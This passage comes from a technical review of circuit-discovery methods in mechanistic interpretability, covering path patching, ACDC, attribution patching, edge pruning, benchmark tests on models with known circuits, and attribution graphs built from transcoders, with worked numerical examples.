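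One pair of prompts may also be too few. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) used path patching to study how Google's Gemma 2-2B processes phrases such as "a piece of cake". He replaced "piece" with "slice" or "chunk", or "cake" with "pie" or "cupcake", and combined the circuits he found. A single replacement can miss parts of the mechanism because the new word is too similar to the original in some respects, while a very different word makes almost any edge seem important. Gomes therefore used several close replacements, but the researcher still has to judge how similar they should be.

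An intervention can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the three-component example, the sender's direct contribution and the middle component's always cancel, so the receiver normally gets a total of 0 from them. The edge patch changes that total to −2.5. If the receiver contains a nonlinear function, its response to that value may not resemble its usual behaviour.

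Setting a head's output to zero carries the same risk. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages from similar prompts instead. The choice of replacement also affects which components appear important. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that a real, closely matched prompt keeps activations nearer to normal than random noise does, and they found fewer important heads this way. They acknowledge, however, that nobody can be certain which set of heads is right without knowing the true mechanism. Li and Janson (2024) report in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that another way of removing components is better than earlier methods at identifying those that matter for recalling facts.

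### Heads that compensate for others

Interventions are hardest to interpret when the rest of the model compensates for the damage. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name, and the negative name movers lowered its logit less. One of them even began to raise it. Judged only by the effect of removing them, the name movers would seem hardly to matter.

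Path patching avoids this problem only at the last step of the circuit. When the receiver is the final state of the stream, all the other heads stay at their clean outputs and cannot compensate, so the name movers' direct effect is large. When the receiver is earlier, such as the name movers' queries, the model recomputes every later head, and some of these may compensate for the patch. The measured effect of an early connection can therefore be smaller than its contribution to the normal computation.

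One remedy is to remove the heads already found and search again, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. They chose eight of them using a threshold they described as arbitrary. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers, but the others did not, and one of those wrote mainly the wrong name. So it is doubtful that all eight exist to serve as backups.

Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this explanation, and they left open how the other heads respond to the removal and whether compensation occurs in other tasks. Whatever the cause, the connections that matter in the damaged model differ somewhat from those that matter in the intact model, so a diagram based on removing parts may describe a mixture of the two.

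### The cost of testing every head

Path patching is slow because it tests every earlier head for each receiver, and each important head then becomes a new receiver. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) proposed Accelerated Path Patching, which first discards heads that are unlikely to matter. They adapted a pruning method, normally used to shrink models, to score heads by the size of their weights multiplied by the difference in activity between clean and corrupted prompts. They combined the heads kept by this method with those kept by ordinary pruning, and applied path patching only to that set.

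The method, which covered only attention heads, was tested on five tasks in four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Pruning reduced the number of heads to search by 56 per cent on average, and the complete procedure needed 59.63 to 93.27 per cent less computation than path patching on the full model.

The faster method missed some of the heads that ordinary path patching found, recovering between 34 and 88 per cent of them depending on the model and task. For the name task in GPT-2 small, it found 18 of 21, and the resulting circuit reproduced 82 per cent of the model's logit difference, compared with 97 per cent for ordinary path patching. In GPT-2 large, it found fewer than half of 193 heads, and the share of the logit difference reproduced fell from 93 to 68 per cent.

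Ordinary path patching is also an imperfect standard. In one task, pruning alone produced a slightly larger circuit that performed better but shared only 72 per cent of the heads found by path patching. Andersen and colleagues concluded that the path-patching circuit may not be the only good one. Their automated version of path patching also uses a stricter threshold for senders in earlier layers. With 12 heads per layer, the formula adds about 0.58 standard deviations to the threshold for a sender in layer 1 and 0.17 for one in layer 11. They intended this adjustment to focus the search on influence that passes through the layers in sequence, but it also makes the method more likely to miss connections between distant layers.

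## Evidence from automated edge search and its tests

Path patching tests the connections into one receiver at a time, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. Automated search applies a single rule to all of them. Researchers can also check the search in a new way, by repeating it on other prompts, tasks and models, or by running it on a model whose circuit they already know.

### The graph that the methods search

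The nodes of the graph are the model's components, plus the embedding and the final output. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. A circuit is a choice of which edges to keep. If $y_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge that stays and 0 for one that goes, the input to node $v$ is

$$x_v=\sum_u\big[\,y_{uv}\,m_u+(1-y_{uv})\,m_u'\,\big],$$

where $m_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $m_u'$ is its saved output from a corrupted prompt. With every $y_{uv}$ at 1, this is the original model. With every $y_{uv}$ at 0, the model responds as it would to the corrupted prompt.

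*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that these methods treat normalization as part of the receiving node. The graph is therefore exact in ordinary transformers, although the virtual weights are not. GPT-2 small's edges allow $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits, too many to test individually, so every method needs a shortcut.

### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It removes edges one at a time:

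1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and start with every edge in place.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the embedding.
3. For each edge into the current node, substitute the corrupted message and run the model, with all earlier removals still in force.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the removal raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
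5. Discard any node that no longer has a route to the output.

An early test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

The threshold applies to each removal separately, so many small losses can add up. The result can also depend on the order of the removals. Suppose a node receives messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, each of which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour of interest is

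$$L=\min(m_1+m_2,\,1).$$

Either message is enough to keep $L$ at 1. If ACDC tests the first edge before the second, it removes the first because $L$ stays at 1. Removing the second edge would then reduce $L$ to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests them in the opposite order, it keeps the first edge instead.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced the separate tests with an estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024). Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's message by the gradient at the receiver, which measures how much the behaviour would change for a small change in the receiver's input:

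$$s_{uv}=(m_u'-m_u)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

The score has a simple relation to virtual weights. Let $\Delta a$ be the change in the sender's activations, so that its message changes by $W_O\,\Delta a$. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to what the receiver reads through its input matrix $W_I$. Leaving normalization aside,

$$s_{uv}=g^\top\,(W_IW_O)\,\Delta a .$$

The matrix in brackets is the virtual weight. EAP therefore scales each stored connection by how much the sender's activity differs between the two prompts and by how much the behaviour depends on the receiver. For example, if the virtual weight between a single sender and receiver is 2.5, the sender's activity falls from 1 to 0, and the gradient is 0.4, the score is −1. As with a path patch, a sender whose activity is the same on both prompts gets a score of 0.

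The estimate assumes the gradient stays constant throughout the change. In the two-message example, the clean total is 2, where $L$ is flat. The gradient there is 0, so EAP scores both edges 0, although removing both would destroy the behaviour.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, write the version that moves between the two prompts' embeddings as

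$$s_{uv}^{\mathrm{IG}}=(m_u'-m_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}},\qquad x^{(k)}=x'+\frac km\,(x-x'),$$

where $x$ is the clean input and $x'$ the corrupted one. If both messages in the example grow in proportion to the input, five steps give totals of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so each edge scores −0.4. With more steps, each score approaches −0.5, and the two together approach the true joint effect of −1.

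Another variant replaces the behaviour $L$ with the KL divergence from the clean output. This removes the need to pick a right and a wrong token, but Zhang and colleagues note that the divergence cannot show whether an edge supports or opposes the right answer. All three versions need a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one in length and wording except for the detail under study.

### Learned masks

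In *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues let each mask value $y_{uv}$ vary between 0 and 1 and adjusted all of them together by gradient descent. The training objective rewards masks that keep the output close to the full model's and penalises them for every edge they retain. At the end, each value becomes 0 or 1. The model's own weights never change. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method, also learns masks.

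Learning the masks together partly accounts for how edges combine. In the example, the penalty favours keeping one of the two edges, but the objective doesn't determine which.

The methods need very different amounts of computation. The table compares these amounts for GPT-2 small, excluding the runs that save the clean and corrupted activations.

| Method | Passes through the model | Must they run in sequence? |
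|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge alone | 32,491 forward | No |
| ACDC | Up to 32,491 forward | Yes, each depends on earlier removals |
| EAP | 2 forward and 1 backward in total | Mostly |
| EAP-IG with $m$ steps | $m$ forward and $m$ backward | No, the steps are independent |
| Edge Pruning | 1 forward and 1 backward per training update | Yes, each update starts from the last |

Learning a mask with 3,000 updates takes several hundred times as much compute as running EAP-IG with five steps, and the compute needed for either method depends little on the number of edges.

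### Standing on the MIB benchmark

Comparisons of search methods now rely less on whether a method recovers a circuit that researchers identified by hand in GPT-2 small. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) covers several models and tasks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* explains that, for MIB, each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and researchers plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size.

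MIB summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer can score better on the first measure but worse on the second. For example, a faithfulness of 1.3 raises the performance ratio, but it also increases the distance because the circuit matches the model less closely.

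On this benchmark, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn masks performed best. In the benchmark's 2025 shared task, an open competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues improved on the individual methods by combining them. They averaged the scores of several methods and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. Their best results came from an ensemble that included both approaches. The gain suggests that the individual methods make partly different mistakes. But the benchmark's scores measure only faithfulness, not whether a circuit contains the right edges.

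### Tests on models with known circuits

Researchers can check the edges directly only in a model whose circuit they already know. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

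InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of artificial models with known circuits. Each begins as a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. A compiler turns the program into transformer weights, which fixes the circuit. Training then produces a new transformer with the same circuit but weights closer to those of conventionally trained models.

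*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran the existing methods on a stricter selection of these models. It kept eight of the 84 InterpBench models built from programs, and excluded 48 because each had the same circuit as one of those eight. It added eight of 30 candidates from a related collection, as the other 22 failed the checks. None of the 16 models in the final test set matched a training model under five tests of similarity.

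The paper also introduced Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits and then applies it to new ones. A graph neural network updates its description of each part of a graph by passing messages between neighbouring parts. The main measure was AUROC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

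On circuits at ten fixed sizes, GCL had a median AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version without message passing. An adapted version of PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, reached 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both GCL and PGExplainer, while ACDC and EAP scored slightly below GCL. When the researchers used every available threshold instead of the ten fixed sizes, ACDC ranked first.

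| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall | Mean circuit–model distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

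The precision and recall columns are for circuits no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method selected. GCL's AUROC in this table comes from a different configuration than its other figures.

A method can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit, because true edges are rare. The median circuit in the test set contains 5.7 per cent of its model's edges. In a graph of 262 edges with 15 true ones, a method could rank 15 wrong edges first and all the true ones immediately after. Its AUROC would be about 0.94, because each true edge would still rank above 232 of the 247 wrong ones, but a circuit made of the top 15 edges would contain no true edges.

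Even the best methods recovered under 60 per cent of the true edges when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit. This is a poor result for reading the output as a wiring diagram, particularly since the test models, whose largest graph has 1,520 edges, are far easier cases than GPT-2 small. The evaluation also merges each head's query, key and value connections, so it does not show whether a method can tell one kind of composition from another.

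Faithfulness, shown in the last column of the table, cannot establish whether a method found the true edges, because a wrong edge may not affect the behaviour and a single missing edge may ruin it. Subnetwork Probing on edges reproduced the models' behaviour almost as well as ACDC but found fewer than half of the true edges. EAP had the highest recall but reproduced the behaviour much less closely.

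### When edge scores do not add up

The second-derivative approximation for two edges that enter the same component already suggested that separate edge scores can miss what the edges do together. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives that approximation from an exact result. Suppose that patching the first edge changes the input $u$ by $d_1$, and patching the second changes it by $d_2$. If $L(u)$ is the measured behaviour as a function of that input, the interaction between the edges is

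$$I=L(u+d_1+d_2)-L(u+d_1)-L(u+d_2)+L(u).$$

This is the joint effect of the two patches minus the sum of their separate effects. To see where it comes from, scale the first change by $s$ and the second by $r$, with both running from 0 to 1. The four terms in $I$ are then the values at the corners of a square. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

$$I=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 d_1^\top\,\nabla^2L(u+s\,d_1+r\,d_2)\,d_2\;ds\,dr,$$

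where $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This equation is exact. If both changes are small, the second derivatives hardly vary across the square, so one can replace them with their value $Q$ at the clean input, which gives the approximation $I\approx d_1^\top Q\,d_2$. The remaining error is third-order in the size of the changes.

For example, if $L(u)=u^2$ and the clean input is 1, changes of 0.1 and 0.2 have separate effects of 0.21 and 0.44 and a joint effect of 0.69. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.04. This equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative, 0.1 × 2 × 0.2.

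The proof covers only patches at one token position, and it requires the behaviour to be smooth, so it does not apply at the corner of a ReLU function. The example with two interchangeable messages has such a corner. Each patch alone has no effect, but both together reduce $L$ from 1 to 0, so the actual interaction is −1, even though $Q$ is 0 at the clean input. The definition of $I$ still holds, but measuring it requires an experiment on the pair.

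EAP uses only first derivatives, so it omits this term. EAP-IG includes some of the curvature but divides it among the individual edges. In the example, its two scores approach −0.5 each. Two edges that each independently contributed half of the effect would get the same scores, so the scores don't show that either edge alone is enough. Testing all pairs would take a lot of computation, since the last MLP block of GPT-2 small alone receives 156 edges, which form 12,090 pairs.

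Comparing GCL with a version without message passing partly tested whether a method benefits from knowing which edges meet. The improvement from 0.926 to 0.946 is small, given that each version varied by about 0.014 between training runs. With every threshold and a different configuration, the gap was larger (0.858 against 0.945). But in two of the other designs, a network that could pass messages between any two components did as well as or better than one restricted to the model's actual graph, so knowing the real connections was not always what helped. The experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that interactions between edges explain GCL's results.

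### Do the same components recur across examples?

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct circuit for a task, so there is nothing to compare a found circuit against. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests two properties that one would still expect a task's circuit to have. It should be consistent, with mostly the same parts recurring from one example to the next, and specific, so that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

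The study tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every node with EAP-IG and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. They repeated this with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. They ran both methods first on whole components and then on individual MLP neurons.

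A task's circuit, $S$, consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and there are $n$ examples, the measure of consistency is

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Under EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6 per cent for components and 3.9 per cent for neurons. Under relevance patching, the figures were 78.4 and 4.5 per cent. Average reuse under EAP-IG was still 38.5 per cent when the count included only components that appeared in every example.

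Despite the low figure for neurons, the search found more than noise. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and each example's circuit includes a fixed 10 per cent of them. That is at least 22,900 neurons, and 3.9 per cent of 22,900 is about 900. If the selection were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the recurring neurons also did far more harm than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones, except in the indirect-object and Boolean-logic tasks. The other 96 per cent may include neurons that matter for only one example, as well as neurons included to fill the quota regardless of their importance.

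### Are the circuits specific to their tasks?

To measure specificity, the researchers removed each task's circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on that task. They subtracted the average loss on the same task from removing the other five tasks' circuits. For component circuits found with EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 percentage points. Removing the circuit for addition, Boolean logic or science questions did about as much damage to a given task as removing that task's own circuit. Relevance patching gave a difference of 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

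Shared components explain most of this. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average component overlap of 0.56. In one of the Llama models, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was.

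Removing the components that one task did not share with another usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself, so these components were mostly not specific to it. The exception was addition, whose own components accounted for 95 per cent of its accuracy but only 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks.

These results weaken evidence from overlap, such as Merullo and colleagues' finding that the name and colour tasks share 78 per cent of their heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that tasks may share heads because many tasks need them, without sharing an algorithm. This is a sound objection to the evidence from overlap, but it does not affect Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the colour task, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

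The study provides less evidence about connections than about components, because the researchers selected nodes, automatically included the edges between them, and intervened by removing whole nodes. If two tasks used the same MLP blocks through different edges, this method would report the same circuit for both. Smaller units seem to be part of the solution, but they bring back the problem of consistency. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse-dictionary features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

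### Searching without corrupted prompts

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the choice of corrupted prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using paraphrases. They took 100 examples of each task, wrote five paraphrases of each, and calculated the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging over paraphrases should cancel much of the effect of wording.

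For each layer, they then collected the averaged gradients of the heads, and separately those of the MLP matrices, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared size. A head or matrix scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples. The method therefore ranks heads and MLP matrices rather than edges.

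On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, the new ranking of heads was often about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, though it was slower to find the important heads on three tasks. Its top ten heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, as did EAP-IG's. Over the whole ranking it did worse, with an average precision of 0.694 compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods, because it tended to miss the induction and duplicate-token heads. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the top heads matter, but weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit. The 12-task comparison still used corrupted prompts to measure how much each head mattered, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases also have to be chosen.

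Their results on specificity differ from those for the larger models. They found nine components that supported all 12 tasks, mainly heads in the first three layers, and heads in later layers that served one task or a few related ones. When they restricted the residual stream to directions from a set of six components specific to the indirect-object task, the preference for the right answer rose on that task and on none of the other 11. The labels are weak evidence of specificity, because the cut-off for "universal" is the top 10 per cent of scores and some components will always pass it. The test on the residual stream is more informative, and suggests that some heads are specific to a task, even if a circuit that also contains the most widely shared components will not be.

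The same method had problems on two number-comparison tasks with Pythia-160M, another small model. Every ranking, including random ones, scored far outside the expected range of 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the score's denominator, the difference between the model's normal performance and its performance with all heads patched. When that difference is close to zero, a slight change in the numerator can look like a large success or failure.

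### How the comparison affects the answer

Even when the circuits are fixed, whether they look alike can depend on how researchers compare them. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied models that predict steps in short logical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Because a program generates the proofs from fixed rules, the researchers could vary names and irrelevant premises without changing the task. Their models had eight layers with 128 heads each.

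One study compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. For each model, it counted how many of the circuit's connections passed through each head and listed the ten heads with the most. On proofs that both models solved, the lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which looks like strong evidence of a shared circuit.

However, many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by choosing the head with the lower number. If all 1,024 heads had tied, it would have listed the first ten heads for both models, giving an overlap of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or counts, the overlap fell to 0.028.

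They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer, the type of component at each end, and whether those components belonged to the circuits for simpler proofs. The overlap was 0.163, but random selections weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. A separate analysis scored individual weights with a method based on EAP-IG and summed the scores for each head. It had no ties at the cut-off, and the overlap between heads was 0.006, about what chance would give.

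Relative circuit size was more stable. The researchers compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints. The same checkpoints led to larger circuits both when the search was repeated and when it treated queries and keys together or separately. This doesn't show that the searches found the same edges, because two circuits can be the same size without sharing any.

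In the circuits for proofs that combine two rules, Sheng and Fu also found attention channels and MLP neurons that did not appear in the circuit for either rule alone. Removing these parts from one of the sparse models reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. This agrees with the finding that circuits of small units are more task-specific than circuits of whole components, though the result comes from one training run on an artificial task.

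### Unstable searches and several adequate circuits

When two searches return different circuits, at least one of them may be wrong, or the model may contain more than one set of edges that can produce the behaviour. Both occur in the example with two interchangeable messages. EAP wrongly gives both edges a score of 0, while ACDC keeps one edge or the other depending on the order in which it tests them, and either result is a sufficient circuit.

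Repeating a search can detect only some of its errors. In the InterpBench comparison, EAP and EAP-IG gave nearly the same scores with different random seeds, but they still missed about 40 per cent of the true edges when the circuit they selected was the same size as the true one. High overlap between runs can also overstate repeatability. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same model more than once, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size gave an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77, although the order of the rankings agreed more than chance would predict.

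Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. This is less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. The main experiments measured the damage from removing these circuits but did not run each circuit alone, so they do not show whether the two methods found different circuits that both work.

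A better test would run each circuit on new prompts with everything outside it replaced. If one fails, the search that produced it is at fault. If both succeed, the next step is to run only the edges they share. The other edges are unnecessary if the shared ones are enough to produce the behaviour. If the shared edges fail, the model has more than one sufficient circuit for that behaviour, at least under that method of replacement.

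There is good evidence that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many such circuits in networks small enough to test every candidate, which rules out an incomplete search as the cause. For a large language model, Sheng and Fu cite 2026 work by a group led by Chen, which penalised the search for reusing edges and found structurally different circuits that were all faithful. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a method by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) that can formally prove that a circuit agrees with a small model across a whole range of inputs, but this does not make the circuit unique.

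Part of the ambiguity comes from searching for the smallest sufficient set of edges. In the example, either edge alone is a correct answer but omits half of the mechanism. A fuller description would include both edges and state that either one is sufficient, which requires testing them together as well as separately. The stored matrices and virtual weights are the same in every such circuit, so the circuits differ only in which connections they include.

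## Evidence from models altered to make connections readable

An ordinary transformer can contain several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour, and many of its virtual weights may never matter. Some researchers have therefore changed the model to make its connections easier to read. One approach replaces the MLP blocks with substitutes made of interpretable features, and another trains the model to use very few connections. In both cases, the researchers still have to show that their findings in the altered model also hold for the original.

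### Replacing the MLP blocks

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block that has many more hidden units, only a few of which are active on any token. Researchers train it to produce the block's output from the block's input. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it as

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

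Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the feature reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it writes. Transcoder features are easier to interpret than the neurons of an ordinary MLP block, and few features are active at once. The connections between them are no more linear, because an MLP block has much the same form. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 4B and allowed 48 active features in each.

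When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often seems to appear many times. On a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In many models, the values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so later layers may need to amplify old information to keep it from being drowned out.

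In *Circuit Tracing*, they therefore used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the substitute for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

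On the Copenhagen prompt, this reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

### Calculating an edge

Small errors accumulate when substitutes replace every MLP block at once. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. It uses the attention patterns and normalization divisors that the original model computes on that prompt. It also adds a fixed error term at each layer and position to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold at each feature.

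An attribution graph shows this model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight. If the two features are at different token positions, the virtual weight is a sum over all the routes through attention heads that connect them, and each route is multiplied by the attention that its heads pay on that prompt.

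In the following example, two heads connect an earlier token to the target's position. The first head's attention weight on that token is 0.4, and the product of the matrices along its route is 2. For the second head, these values are 0.1 and −3. A second source, at the target's own position, connects to the target only through the residual stream.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
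|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature at the earlier token | 4 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature at the same token | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Error term | | | −0.7 |
| Total input to the target | | | 2.8 |

If the target's threshold is 1, it is active with a value of 2.8. Without the feature at the earlier token, its input would be 0.8 and it would be off.

On another prompt, the two heads' attention values might be swapped. The first virtual weight would then be 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = −1, and the edge would be −4 instead of 2, although no stored parameter has changed. An edge in an attribution graph is therefore a poor match for the lasting strength of a synapse. Ameisen and colleagues say that, ideally, units and edges would stay valid for every input, and that their graphs fall short of this.

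The graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. To prune them, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output through all its paths, and keep those that account for most of the total influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on their measure of completeness, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

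### How closely the replacement matches

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for, but only because error terms make up the difference. A fairer test leaves out the error terms and has the replacement model compute its own attention patterns. In that test, with the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

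The graphs also show how much of a computation the features miss. This missing part appears as error terms, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so influence cannot be traced back past them. In the cross-layer graph for a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, compared with 37 per cent in a graph built from single-layer transcoders. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

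### Testing edges by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. One graph, of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes sums ending in 5.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the path for approximate size was mostly unaffected. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. These results therefore support the separation between the two paths better than they support any exact account of how the model reaches a particular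 digit.

These experiments test less than they seem to. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on another was almost certain to match the graph, which uses the same linear weights. Effects at the next step are the informative ones, such as whether suppressing feature A weakens feature C by weakening feature B. The researchers also changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features to large negative values, rather than to zero, to change the model's answer. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

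Two broader tests did not rely on chosen examples. In the first, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In the second, they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the responses. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably over the following layers. Attribution graphs are therefore fairly good evidence for short causal chains but much weaker evidence for long ones.

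Yang and colleagues replaced the model's MLP blocks before running any of their interventions. They describe the circuits they found as genuine causal mechanisms, but these experiments can establish that only for the altered model.

### Explaining where heads attend

Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show how the model found that token, which is the step that makes this induction. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right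 answer.

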